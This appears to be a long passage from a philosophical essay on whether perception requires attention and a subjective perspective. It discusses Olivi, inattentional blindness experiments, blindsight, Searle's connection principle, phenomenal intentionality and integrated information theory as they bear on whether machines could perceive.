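Recent philosophers have given fuller accounts of attention that don't rely on virtual rays. In *Attention* (2014), Wayne Wu argues that attention is selection for action. Someone at a breakfast table faces a cup, a jug and a newspaper, and could lift, push or ignore any of them. To act, they have to link one of these things to one of the possible responses. Attending to the cup means selecting it to guide what they do. Wu's account also covers mental actions, such as trying to remember a name.

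Wu's account requires a subject who acts, since the selection has to guide something the person does. A filter in the optic nerve selects signals, but that doesn't mean anyone is attending. But the account gives little support to Olivi. The cup and the jug are both available for selection, which suggests that perception has supplied them before attention picks one. The account also allows for perceivers who take in a scene and do nothing about it.

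Sebastian Watzl argues in his 2017 book *Structuring Mind* that attention gives the mind an order of priority, which makes some things central in experience and others peripheral. A person at a concert may follow the singer while the piano stays in the background. Watzl treats attending as something the subject does, though not always on purpose, because a sudden noise can also change the order. But the person at the concert still hears the piano, so on this account we can experience things we aren't focusing on. A defender of the second premise might instead make the weaker claim that every experience has some order of this kind. Attention would then be necessary for a point of view on the whole scene, but not for perceiving each thing in it.

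John Campbell comes closest to the idea that attention gives a mental state its object. His 2002 book *Reference and Consciousness* is about how we understand words like "that". Suppose a friend looks out over a crowded harbour and says "that boat is sinking". You know what the words mean, but you don't know which boat your friend is talking about until you pick it out by sight. On Campbell's view, your conscious attention to the boat gives you this knowledge and lets you think about that boat in particular. This requires a conscious subject but not always a deliberate act, because a flare fired from the deck could draw your attention to the boat without your deciding to look.

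However, attention here gives a thought its object. Campbell takes conscious experience of the boat to be more basic than thinking about it and to make such thinking possible. So his account supports the second premise better when the premise is about understanding than when it is about perceiving. Someone who couldn't pick out the boat wouldn't fully understand what the friend had said, even if the boat was somewhere in view all along.

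The three accounts differ over how much the subject has to do, but none implies Olivi's conclusion that we perceive a thing only after turning our attention to it. Burge, who denies that perceiving is something the individual does, could accept much of their claims about attention.

### A machine built to attend

In *The Priority of Attention* (1986), Richard Lind uses attention to argue that a machine could have intentionality, whereas the old argument uses it to exclude machines. He agrees with Searle that a machine doesn't show intelligence just by producing the same outputs as a person. He asks instead whether a machine could be conscious of objects as we are. He reflects on the structure of that consciousness and argues that we can analyse intentionality in terms of attention, which is more primitive. Attention accompanies selective processes in the nervous system, so Lind concludes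 that a machine that carried out such processes would be capable of intentionality.

Lind therefore accepts something very like the second premise and treats it as a specification for engineers. Anyone who thinks that attention is what gives a state its object has to take this seriously, because selecting is something that machines can obviously do. (Engineers also use the word "attention" for an operation inside neural networks, though the shared name doesn't show that it is the same thing.)

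Lind's argument is weakest where it infers attention from the processes that accompany it. Even if the two always occur together in human brains, a machine might have the selective processes without the awareness that Lind found in reflection. Selection is also very common. A radio tuned to one station selects one signal and filters out the rest without attending to the broadcast, so Lind needs to say which kind of selection is enough for attention.

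Kopp and Gärdenfors's *Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots* (2001) describes R1, a robot built at Lund University that uses an arm to pick up Lego bricks moving along a conveyor belt. One camera finds a brick and guides the arm over it. Another, next to the gripper, compares the brick with stored views, each paired with a turn of the wrist. R1 handled a single brick well enough, and it looked purposeful because the arm adjusted when someone moved the brick. When there were two bricks on the belt, it often picked up neither, because it kept switching between them and had no way of staying with one.

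Kopp and Gärdenfors conclude that R1 lacks attention and propose four requirements for a robot that has it. The robot must identify the relevant objects, select one, direct its sensors at it and keep its focus there. They exclude cases in which an event merely attracts attention. They have in mind something like a person searching a wood for chanterelles, whose attention is on yellow mushrooms even if there are none. That is a good example of directedness on an object that doesn't exist. But Kopp and Gärdenfors often use "intentional" to mean having goals, and a robot's steady pursuit of a goal wouldn't settle whether its states are about bricks in their own right or only because its builders wanted it to pick up bricks.

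R1's failure is good evidence that a system which deals with particular things needs some way of sticking to one of them, but it doesn't show that attention is the source of aboutness. The first requirement on the list is that the robot identify the relevant objects, and it selects one only after that. Kopp and Gärdenfors say that both steps need internal representations of objects. A robot that met all four requirements would therefore have states about bricks before it attended to any of them, and Lind's proposal would need some other explanation of how the robot got those states.

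## What experiments show about perceiving without attention

To test whether distracted people see more than they report, psychologists have them concentrate on one thing while another is in plain view. They then ask more probing questions than "Did you see anything?"

"No attention, no perception" could mean that people can't notice or report what they don't attend to, that they have no conscious experience of it, or that their visual systems only register it. An experiment can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

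### Missing a gorilla

The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock studied what they called inattentional blindness, the failure to see something visible because one's attention is on something else. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes their usual task. A large cross appears briefly on a screen, and people judge which of its arms is longer. On the fourth trial an unexpected object appears with the cross, and afterwards people say whether they saw anything else. About 25% missed the object when they were looking at the cross and the object was slightly to one side. About 75% missed it when it appeared exactly where they were looking and the cross was slightly to one side. People usually saw the object on a later trial in which they looked for it and ignored the cross, so it wasn't too faint to see.

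Simons and Chabris tested whether people would also miss something larger that stayed in view for longer. They made 75-second videos of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. Viewers counted one team's passes (the easy task) or kept separate counts of its bounce passes and aerial passes (the hard task). After about 45 seconds, a woman in a gorilla suit spent five seconds walking through the players. The experimenters filmed everyone together for the "opaque" videos and overlaid separate recordings for the "transparent" ones, in which people seemed to pass through each other.

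The results cover 192 viewers, half of whom saw a woman with an umbrella instead of the gorilla. These are the shares who missed the gorilla, with 12 viewers in each group.

| Video | Easy task, white team | Easy task, black team | Hard task, white team | Hard task, black team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 92% | 33% | 92% | 75% |
| Opaque | 58% | 17% | 50% | 42% |

Each viewer accounts for about eight percentage points, so the smaller gaps mean little. The difference between the teams is more reliable. Across all the gorilla videos, 73% of those watching the white team missed the gorilla, against 42% of those watching the black team. The gorilla was black and crossed the path of the ball viewers were following, so what they noticed seems to have depended more on the kind of thing they were attending to than on where they were attending. In another version the gorilla stopped, faced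 the camera and thumped its chest, and six of 12 new viewers still missed it.

Viewers who didn't report the gorilla may have seen it and forgotten it before anyone asked, an explanation known as inattentional amnesia. Simons and Chabris reply with an earlier experiment that used the woman with the umbrella. About a third of viewers reported her when the video ran until she had left the scene. Only 7% did when the experimenters stopped the video with her halfway across the court, although she was in the last image they saw. If viewers were seeing her and then forgetting, more of them should have reported her when asked sooner. The result is therefore not evidence of forgetting, though the lower figure may only reflect her shorter time on screen.

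Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, still treats it as an open question whether the failure is one of experience or memory. He also asks whether it comes from a lack of attention or a lack of expectation. This second question matters for Olivi's argument because people watching a basketball game don't expect to see a gorilla. When an object is both unattended and unexpected, the experiment can't show by itself that a lack of attention caused the failure.

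Simons and Chabris conclude that there is no conscious perception without attention. They use "perceive" to mean having a conscious experience, and they allow that an object may influence people who never perceive it in this sense. So their conclusion doesn't settle how much the visual system processes the gorilla.

### A cautious "no"

These studies depend on what people say when someone asks whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, point out that people may answer "no" even if they saw something. They may be unsure of what they saw, worry that they won't be able to describe it, or fear that a "yes" would suggest they weren't concentrating on the task.

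Signal detection theory separates how well people can see something from how willing they are to say they saw it. It assumes that each person has some amount of evidence that an object was there, which varies even when there was no object because vision is noisy. People answer "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion, which is higher for cautious people. To estimate the criterion, experimenters must also ask people who were shown nothing unusual. Nartker and colleagues believe they were the first to do this in a study of inattentional blindness.

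In their largest experiment, with 10,830 people, participants counted how often white squares bounced off the sides of a box. For three quarters of the participants, an orange or green shape also crossed the screen for five seconds. Everyone then said whether they had noticed something new.

| | Answered "yes" | Answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Extra shape on screen | 71.0% (hits) | 29.0% (misses) |
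| No extra shape | 7.2% (false alarms) | 92.8% (correct rejections) |

The calculation turns the two rates of "yes" answers into positions on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle and written *z*. A rate of 71.0% becomes 0.55, and 7.2% becomes −1.46.

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms) = 0.55 + 1.46 = 2.01
- Bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)] = −½ (0.55 − 1.46), or about 0.45

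Sensitivity would be zero if people said "yes" equally often with and without the shape. A positive bias means they leaned towards "no", and zero bias means they favoured neither answer. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the formulas give 84% hits and 16% false alarms, so on this model caution accounts for nearly half of the misses.

These figures describe everyone who took part. To find out whether the people who said "no" had detected anything, Nartker and colleagues told them about the extra object and made them guess its features. In their first experiment, 374 people did a version of the cross task while a red line appeared on the left or right. Of the 107 who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 68 (63.6%) chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, 58.5% of those who reported noticing nothing correctly chose the line's colour from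 two options.

In the experiment with the bouncing squares, the effect was much smaller. The 2,339 people who had missed the shape were slightly better than chance at judging its colour (*d′* = 0.12) and form (*d′* = 0.23), but not which side it had been on. For people with no bias, those sensitivities correspond to about 52% and 55% correct. The sample is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but these people had picked up very little about the shape.

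In comments published with Nartker and colleagues' paper, a reviewer estimated how many people the first experiment had wrongly classed as blind. Of the 107 people classed as blind, 39 chose the wrong side, so about 39 others probably chose the right side by luck. That leaves about 29 who knew the answer. Counting them as having seen the line lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%, so it still occurs. Nartker and colleagues reject this calculation because it assumes that each person either saw the line or didn't. They think seeing comes in degrees and that inattention makes it worse without abolishing it.

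A third experiment also asked people how confident they were. Even the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing located the line better than chance. But the 601 who were only fairly confident did no better than chance, which weakens the case for residual sight. The reviewer also noticed that 18 of the 204 said they were highly confident about the line's side, and suspected that these people had misread the scale. Nartker and colleagues reply that someone can be sure there was nothing there and also sure that, if there was something, it was on the left. That is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the more confident group did better, and this result needs repeating.

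Another reviewer asked whether the correct guesses might be unconscious. In other experiments, people correctly guess features of images that flash by too quickly to see, while insisting they saw nothing. Nartker and colleagues accept this possibility. They think a deliberate, correct judgement about colour is normally evidence of conscious seeing, but they call this interpretation tentative. On either interpretation, information about the object's colour and shape influenced people's answers.

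A defender of the attention premise could still say that these people were paying some attention. They were looking at the screen, and some of their attention may have strayed to the extra object.

### Animals in the corner of the eye

In *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention* (2002), Li, VanRullen and colleagues gave participants a task meant to use up as much of their attention as possible. Five letters, all Ts and Ls turned at random angles, appeared in the middle of a screen, and participants had to say whether the letters were all the same. Meanwhile, a photograph flashed away from the centre for 27 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it contained an animal. For comparison, the experimenters sometimes replaced the photograph with a single letter or a disc that was half red and half green.

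| Task away from the centre | Correct when done alone | Correct when done with the five letters |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an animal in the photograph? | 76% | no significant change |
| Is the letter a T or an L? | 74% | 51% |
| Is red on the left or the right? | 78% | 51% |

Guessing would give 50%, so while the letters occupied them, people could still pick out photographs of mammals, birds, fish and insects that they had never seen before, but they couldn't tell which half of a disc was red. Their scores on the five letters didn't fall. They probably weren't glancing at the photograph first, because shortening the display of the letters by only 66 thousandths of a second cut the average score from 77% to 66%.

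The main experiment had only five participants, two of whom had co-written the paper, and training on all the tasks together usually took more than ten hours. Training alone can't explain the result, since equal practice didn't help with the single letters or the discs. However, the participants knew that photographs were coming and were looking for animals. Although they weren't attending to the place where the photograph appeared, they were attentive to animals in a broader sense, which Olivi might have called a general alertness.

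Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama (2011), in *Natural-Scene Perception Requires Attention*, argued that the distracting tasks in earlier studies had been too easy. They had people follow moving discs or watch for a particular item in a stream of numbers and letters. On the last trial, a natural scene such as a mountain appeared in the background, and some people failed to notice it. People also recognised scenes less well when they had to do two tasks at once, but only if the main task was demanding enough. Harder tasks impaired recognition more, according to the APS bulletin *New Research From Psychological Science*.

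This weakens the case for scene perception without attention, but it doesn't prove that attention is necessary. Someone who thinks it is can always explain a successful recognition by saying that some attention was left over. That can't be the whole answer to Li and colleagues, because the leftover attention wasn't enough to recognise a T or a red half-disc. Cohen and colleagues would also have to say that recognising an animal takes less attention than recognising a letter. That may be true, but testing it requires a measure of leftover attention that doesn't depend on whether people recognise the scene.

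Harder tasks could also interfere by using up general processing capacity. Perceptual load theory holds that a demanding task leaves little capacity for anything irrelevant to it. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (2026) describes a computer model that got worse at detecting a change in the angle of one striped patch as the number of other patches increased. A processing limit can therefore produce this kind of decline in a system that need not be conscious, so the decline alone isn't evidence about what people consciously see.

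### Attending to what one can't see

Blindsight, unlike sleep, seems to separate attention from consciousness. It can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most signals from the eyes. People with blindsight say they see little or nothing in the affected part of their visual field. But when an experimenter makes them guess what is there, they can do much better than chance.

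Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1999), in *Attention without awareness in blindsight*, used a standard test of attention. A cue indicates where something is likely to appear. If people then respond faster or more accurately to things that appear there, the cue has drawn their attention to that place. Because the test measures responses rather than what people say they see, experimenters can use it in a region where the person reports seeing nothing.

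Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004) asked a patient known as GY to judge the orientation of things that he wasn't aware of. He answered faster when a cue had indicated where to attend. His accuracy didn't fall, so he wasn't just rushing. They concluded that attention may be necessary for visual awareness but isn't sufficient for it. Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood, in *Attended but unseen*, tested people without brain damage and also concluded that attention isn't sufficient for visual awareness.

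One objection is that GY attended to a place rather than to the object that appeared there, so his case wouldn't show that someone can attend to an object without seeing it. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* responds by citing experiments by Norman and colleagues as compelling evidence that people can attend to objects they aren't conscious of.

Another objection is that GY may have been slightly aware of what he was judging and cautious about saying so. Ian Phillips, who worked with Nartker on the studies of inattentional blindness, has argued that blindsight is a degraded form of conscious vision. If he is right, GY's case, the best-known evidence for unconscious attention, no longer shows that attention can occur without awareness. The same argument about cautious reporting helps to show that inattentive people see more than they say.

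### What survives of the claim

The experiments give good support to the claim that people usually need attention to notice and report things, though there are exceptions. Simons and Chabris describe how people doing the cross task usually noticed their own name even when they weren't expecting it, but tended to miss it if one letter was changed. Something must have distinguished the name from the altered version before the name caught their attention, just as something must distinguish a baby's whimper from the sound of a passing lorry before the parent wakes.

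Whether conscious experience requires attention is still unsettled. The answer depends partly on whether people who deny noticing anything, but then guess correctly, had a faint experience or none. GY was attending, so his case bears only on whether attention is enough for experience.

The visual system seems to do more with unattended things than register them. Nartker and colleagues mention experiments in which shapes that people failed to notice affected how quickly and accurately they did their main task. Brain recordings also show responses to Kanizsa figures in people who don't notice them. In these figures, discs with wedges cut out make viewers see the edges of a triangle that isn't drawn. If an inattentive person's visual system supplies those edges, it is doing more than registering light, because it presents a shape that isn't there. The recordings can't prove that it does, since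 the brain's response might reflect an earlier stage of processing. Another experiment found no difference between the brain's responses to unnoticed words and to meaningless strings of letters, so inattention may affect reading more than the processing of shapes.

Olivi's defender can accept all this and reserve the word "perception" for conscious seeing, a restriction that "What it is to have a perspective" takes up. But if GY really was unaware of what he was judging, the defender would have to say that he attended and answered correctly without perceiving anything. Something besides attention would then be needed to make his responses count as perception.

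## What it is to have a perspective

If attention wasn't enough to make GY perceive what he judged, he may have lacked a perspective, which is what the old argument's second premise is about. People use the word "perspective" in at least three senses, and a single example of a machine is enough to distinguish them.

Imagine a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. It has a camera, and as it drives around it builds a map of the building, with a marker for its own position.

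The robot has a *viewpoint*, because its camera is in one place at a time and misses whatever is behind it. A security camera has a viewpoint too, but the robot also keeps track of where its viewpoint is, so it can work out that a pillar on its left will be on its right when it comes back down the corridor.

The robot may also have an *aspectual perspective*, which is a way of taking things. Suppose it enters the main hall by the north door and maps a grey pillar. A week later it enters by the south door, where the same pillar has a large poster on it, and adds a second pillar to the map. Until the software merges the two entries, the robot can plan a route to one without treating it as a route to the other. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star is in a similar position. The logician Gottlob Frege explained this case without mentioning consciousness. He held that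 the two names present the same planet in different ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

A system has a *subjective perspective* if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase "something it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", which proposed that a creature has conscious states if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. Bats find their way by sonar, and Nagel argued that even a complete description of the sonar wouldn't tell us what using it is like for the bat. Nobody knows whether there is anything it is like to be the robot. Its behaviour can't settle the question because, as Nagel remarked, a robot might behave like a person and experience nothing.

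### When "no perspective, no perception" is true

If a perspective is just a viewpoint, the claim is true but rules out almost no systems. Even the photocell at a supermarket door has a viewpoint, because it gathers light from a particular place.

The claim is also true of aspectual perspectives, at least if perceiving means having sensory states that present things as being some way. The photocell has no such perspective, because its current is the same whatever blocks the beam. But the robot may well have one, so the claim, read this way, gives no reason to think that every machine lacks perception.

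A subjective perspective is the only one of the three kinds that the robot might clearly lack, and philosophers disagree about whether perception requires one. Burge, for example, thinks that a perception can be unconscious. A defender of Olivi could use the word "perception" only for conscious seeing. The claim that perception requires a subjective perspective would then be true, but it would mean only that conscious seeing is conscious, and we would still have to ask whether the robot's states are about pillars.

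Crane claims that to have a mind is to have a perspective on the world, and he treats this as another way of saying that there is something it is like to be conscious. His claim therefore brings the aspectual and subjective senses of "perspective" close together. Many philosophers instead divide mental states into those that are about something, such as beliefs, and those that feel like something, such as pains. Crane objects that this division leaves no good reason for calling both kinds mental. He quotes Richard Rorty's complaint that pains and beliefs seem to have nothing in common except our refusal to call them physical. Pains and beliefs do have something in common if every mental state presents the world in some way to someone.

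Crane thinks it uncontroversial that many mental states are not conscious, so his notion of a perspective has to cover the beliefs people keep while asleep. That makes room for unconscious states in a creature that is sometimes conscious, but it doesn't settle whether a robot with only unconscious states has a perspective. To exclude the robot, someone would have to show that only something capable of experience can take things under an aspect.

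### Searle's argument from aspect to consciousness

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), Searle argued that all unconscious intentionality must be accessible in principle to consciousness. He called this the connection principle. He gave a fuller, seven-step version of the argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

1. Some things really have intentionality, and others we only describe as if they did. Water running downhill isn't really trying to reach the bottom.
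2. Unconscious beliefs and desires really have it. A man in dreamless sleep really does believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
3. Every state that really has intentionality presents its object under some aspects and not others, and the difference matters to the person. Someone can want water without wanting H2O.
4. Facts about behaviour and the brain, described from the outside, don't add up to a fact about aspects. Anyone who goes looking for water is also going looking for H2O.
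5. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists of nothing but processes in the brain.
6. An unconscious state can therefore keep its aspect only by being a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. To call a state unconscious but intentional is thus to say that something in the brain is capable of causing conscious thoughts.

Steps 2 to 5 create a puzzle. The sleeper's belief presents Denver under some aspect, yet it consists entirely of brain processes, which supposedly have no aspects. Searle answers by comparing the belief to a poison. A liquid in a bottle counts as poison because of what it would do to someone who drank it, and the sleeper's brain state counts as a belief because of the conscious thoughts it could cause.

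If the argument works, a system that could never be conscious has no intentionality at all. Searle accepts this consequence in reply to an objection he credits to Ned Block, who asked why there couldn't be an "intentional zombie", a creature with beliefs and desires but no consciousness. We could program such a creature to say that it wants water but not H2O. Searle answers that we would have to ask what it means by "water". Following the American philosopher W. V. Quine, he argues that its words would always fit more than one interpretation, just as "rabbit" could mean a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, so there would be no fact about which one it meant. He would presumably say the same about the robot's two pillars.

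The argument depends mostly on step 4. Searle is right that much behaviour fits both descriptions. But he also grants that facts about the brain are causally sufficient for any mental fact, and that someone with perfect knowledge of the brain might be able to infer from its state that a person wanted water rather than H2O. His point is that this would still be an inference. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that Searle confuses a claim about what exists with a claim about how we know it. Searle explicitly denies that his point is about knowledge, but having to infer a fact doesn't show that it is something beyond the facts we infer it from. For example, we also have to infer from the motion of a gas's molecules that the gas is hot.

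Schröder also objects to step 6. The possibility that a state will become conscious doesn't give it an aspect in the way that actually being conscious does. If the sleeper's brain state has no aspect of its own, its ability to cause a thought that has one doesn't change that, just as a match isn't hot because it could start a fire. And if an ability is enough, Searle needs to explain why it has to be an ability to cause conscious thoughts, and not, for example, the ability of the robot's map entries to send it to different sides of the pillar.

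Several critics suspect that Searle assumes consciousness at the outset. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Robert Van Gulick argued that Searle's notion of an aspect tacitly assumes consciousness. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) traces the argument to an assumption that having a subjective point of view implies being conscious. This assumption would enter at step 3, where the aspect must matter from the agent's own point of view. If that means a conscious point of view, step 3 already contains the conclusion. If it means only that the agent treats the same thing differently depending on how it encounters it, the robot qualifies, and step 4 is much weaker.

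Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle never explains why aboutness should need consciousness. On their reading, his argument is just that he can't think of anything else that separates real intentionality from the imitation. They joke that it might as well be relative humidity or the time of day. (They aren't defending zombies, and they find it plausible that there couldn't be any.)

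Fodor and Lepore also offer a possible counterexample. People with a word on the tip of their tongue often guess its first letter and number of syllables correctly. On a standard account, the word's entry in memory is active, but not active enough to become conscious. When it does become conscious, it has very different effects. Fodor and Lepore suggest that a state with such different effects may no longer be the same state, in which case the original one could never have been conscious. They admit that this objection is technical and that they find questions about when two possible states are the same difficult.

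The words "in principle" raise a further difficulty. Searle imagines people whose brains are in the same state as ours when we want water, but who can never become conscious of wanting it. He says that their desire is still accessible in principle and that something merely blocks it. That seems too generous, because the same reasoning would count unconscious grammatical rules as mental, and Searle wanted to exclude them. If another group of people were conscious of the grammatical rules that their brains apply, we could equally say that something merely blocks our own awareness of those rules.

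### Experience as the source of aboutness

Other philosophers agree with Searle that aboutness depends on experience, but say more about how it does. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, some states are about things simply because of what it is like to have them, and all other aboutness comes at least partly from those states. Brian Loar, Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Uriah Kriegel are among its best-known supporters.

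Horgan and Tienson ask readers to look at a red pen. The red appears as the pen's colour, and the pen appears at a certain place relative to the viewer. They argue that any experience just like this one must present a red pen. Loar adds the case of a brain in a vat that a computer stimulates exactly as the world stimulates a normal brain. This brain would seem to have experiences and thoughts that match the normal brain's, although it has never been in contact with a pen. He concludes that contact with things can't be what makes a mind directed at them, though he accepts that it helps determine which things a thought refers to.

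Charles Siewert's argument bears most directly on perception. Suppose it looks to you as if something X-shaped is in front of you. The way it looks is accurate if something X-shaped is there, and nobody has to interpret your experience first. If Siewert is right, anything with visual experience like ours automatically has states that can be accurate or inaccurate, which the automatic door lacked.

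His argument shows at most that experience is enough for aboutness, but the argument against machines works only if experience is necessary. Supporters often return to Quine's rabbits to argue that it is. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth, they say, couldn't tell whether people were thinking about rabbits or about undetached parts of rabbits. Yet we do think about rabbits, and supporters hold that only the difference in how the two thoughts feel could settle which one we are having.

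This argument implies that experience involves something beyond the physical facts, because it claims that physical facts leave open what people are thinking about and that experience determines it. Anyone who believes that minds are entirely physical will therefore reject one of its premises. The argument also requires abstract thoughts to have a distinctive feel, and people who look for this feel in their own experience disagree about what they find. One sceptic, Robert Wilson, thought that George Bush was President and noticed images of a speech on CNN. When he had the same thought again after walking around the room, he noticed nothing specific to Bush.

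What the theory implies for a system without experience depends on how it says aboutness spreads from conscious states to others. In Searle's version, it spreads to states that can cause conscious ones. Loar, Horgan and Tienson think it spreads to states with the right connections to conscious ones. The robot's map would have neither link if the robot had no experience. Kriegel, however, thinks an unconscious state is about whatever an ideal interpreter, an imaginary and perfectly rational being who knows all the other facts, would take it to be about. This interpreter might well take the map entry to be about a pillar. The robot's state would then be about the pillar, but only in the derived way that words on a page are about things.

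Supporters also usually limit their claim to intentional states that actually exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory can therefore allow for merely possible states whose aboutness has nothing to do with experience. Someone who accepts the theory still needs a further argument to show that nobody could ever build a machine with such states.

### Unconscious states

The most obvious objection is that many states seem to be about things without being conscious. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory a nonstarter for this reason. The sleeper believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, and GY may have detected things without seeing them.

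Searle's account works well for the sleeper, because the man can consciously think about Denver when he wakes. It works less well for someone who sincerely says and consciously thinks that men and women are equally able, yet consistently treats women as less able. Most of us would say this person has an unconscious sexist belief. Christopher Peacocke used a case like this to argue that the conscious thoughts a state produces don't determine what someone believes.

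GY's states, and states in early vision that nobody is ever aware of, are harder still. Some supporters deny that such states are about anything. Others, including David Bourget and David Pitt, suggest that some of them may involve experiences we are unaware of. That would save the theory but make it harder to be confident that the robot has no experience. If my visual system can have experiences I know nothing about, I can't rule out experience in the robot just because it shows no sign of it.

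Supporters who deny that these states are about anything point out that their view doesn't conflict with cognitive science. Everyone agrees that unconscious states vary with things in the surroundings, guide behaviour and don't feel like anything. The remaining disagreement is over whether such states really have intentionality. This matters for the old argument, though it can start to look like a dispute about a word. On that argument, a system that did everything unconscious vision does for a person would still be blind.

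### Explaining experience by representation

Brie Gertler objected to Siewert that being about things might give rise to experience, rather than the reverse. The two would then always occur together, but for a different reason from the one he gave.

Fred Dretske and Michael Tye developed theories of this kind. They hold that a state represents red because of its causal or informational links with red things, a relation that philosophers call tracking. An experience of red is then a representation of red that meets further conditions, such as Tye's requirement that it be ready to influence what the creature believes and wants. Introspection supports this approach, because if you look at a red pen and try to attend to your experience instead of the pen, you seem to find only the pen's redness. Dretske and Tye conclude that what an experience is like consists in what it represents.

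If they are right, a subjective perspective is not something extra that a system needs before its states can be about anything. We would find out whether the robot has one by looking at what its states track and how it uses them. The robot might turn out to have experience, which many people would find hard to believe.

Supporters of the phenomenal theory reply that the tracking theory gets colour experience wrong. The states involved in seeing a ripe tomato track how its skin reflects light, but the tomato seems to have a simple redness spread over its surface, and nothing about reflected light appears in the experience. They also find it mysterious how merely tracking something could present it to the mind. Both objections have some force, though supporters of the phenomenal theory don't fully explain how experience presents things either, since they take it as basic that it does.

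The two approaches conflict only if each is used to explain the other's starting point. Perhaps all aboutness comes from experience, and experience is itself a form of tracking. In that case, nothing could have aboutness without experience, but a machine that tracked things in the right way could have both.

### Measuring an intrinsic perspective

Most accounts of subjective perspective offer no way to tell which systems have one, but integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, offers a formula. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that it starts from six properties that every experience supposedly has. Two of these are that an experience exists for itself and that it forms a whole, which nobody could divide into separate experiences. The theory's proponents then try to work out what a physical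 system must be like to have these properties. In the theory, one quantity identifies where in a system there is a single subject, and another, Φ (phi), measures the amount of consciousness.

The theory gives a score of zero to a strictly feedforward network, in which signals only ever travel from input towards output.

1. According to *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a system exists from its own intrinsic perspective only if it has causal power over itself.
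2. To see whether the system has this power as a whole, we imagine cutting it into parts in every possible way. Some cuts block influence in only one direction. For each cut, we calculate how much less the system's present state tells us about its past and next states.
3. The score depends on the cut that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, the parts don't form a single whole.
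4. In a feedforward network, later layers never influence earlier ones, so a cut that blocks influence from later to earlier layers changes nothing.
5. The loss at that cut is zero, so the score is zero. The same reasoning applies to any group of units inside the network.

In a simplified example, two units, A and B, can each be on or off. If each copies the other, their present state determines their next one. Blocking A's influence on B makes B as likely to be on as off, which loses one bit of information. Blocking B's influence on A also loses one bit, so either cut loses information. If instead B copies A but A responds only to something outside the pair, B has no influence on A, and blocking that direction loses nothing.

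This is a precise version of the idea that a purely reactive system has no perspective, however well it behaves. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a small system called PQRS, which scores 391.25 on the theory's scale, and a 117-unit computer that exactly simulates its output. The computer has a more feedforward design and scores less than 6.

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this feature to argue against the theory in a 2019 paper called "The Unfolding Argument". A recurrent network has loops, so its units can influence their own later states. Suppose such a network runs for ten steps. We can build ten copies of it, one for each step, and replace every connection that loops back with one that leads forward to the next copy. The unfolded network is much larger and has no loops, but it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, as a large enough table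 of stored answers would.

Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could show that one network is conscious and the other isn't. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people say and do, and the two networks would say and do the same things. Looking inside the networks doesn't help, because the theory is meant to explain which internal features matter. If the theory's supporters accept the unfolded network's reports of experience, the theory is false, because it gives that network a score of zero. If they dismiss those reports, nothing could count against the theory.

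Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that this treats behaviour as the only evidence. We know from our own case that we are conscious, so researchers can develop a theory using human brains and then extend it to other systems if it explains the human cases best. Some evidence comes from stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse. The response is varied and spreads widely when someone is awake, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is more uniform and stays near where the pulse was applied. Barrett and colleagues call this work encouraging and clinically useful, but add that the results fit weaker versions of the theory, and arguably rival theories, equally well.

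Doerig and two colleagues answered in 2022 that supporters of the theory can't defend it by appealing to their own first-person experience, since an unfolded copy of one of them would insist just as firmly that it was conscious. They are right, but anyone who thinks that behaviour can't settle who is conscious faces the same problem, because Searle's zombie would also insist that it was conscious.

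Marius Usher (2021) instead challenged the claim that the two networks are equivalent. He argued that they match only in their outputs for fixed inputs, and would differ in how their activity unfolds over time and how they respond to damage. This makes a perfect feedforward copy of a person much less likely, but we can't infer from it which of two differently built systems is conscious.

### Current computers

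On this theory, the physical structure of the machine matters, not the program it runs. A language model that adds each new word to its own input has a loop of a kind, but that isn't enough. *From cacophony to hierarchy* explains that current AI systems are unlikely to have a high Φ, partly because their designs are largely feedforward. An ordinary computer would be unlikely to have a high Φ even when running a program full of loops, because its processor fetches and carries out instructions one after another. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) concludes, much like the old argument, that computers may soon behave as if they perceive and understand the world as we do, but that nothing would feel like anything or mean anything to them.

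Under the same theory, the delivery robot could gain a perspective without any change in its map or behaviour. Engineers would only have to run its program on hardware whose parts influenced one another in the right way.

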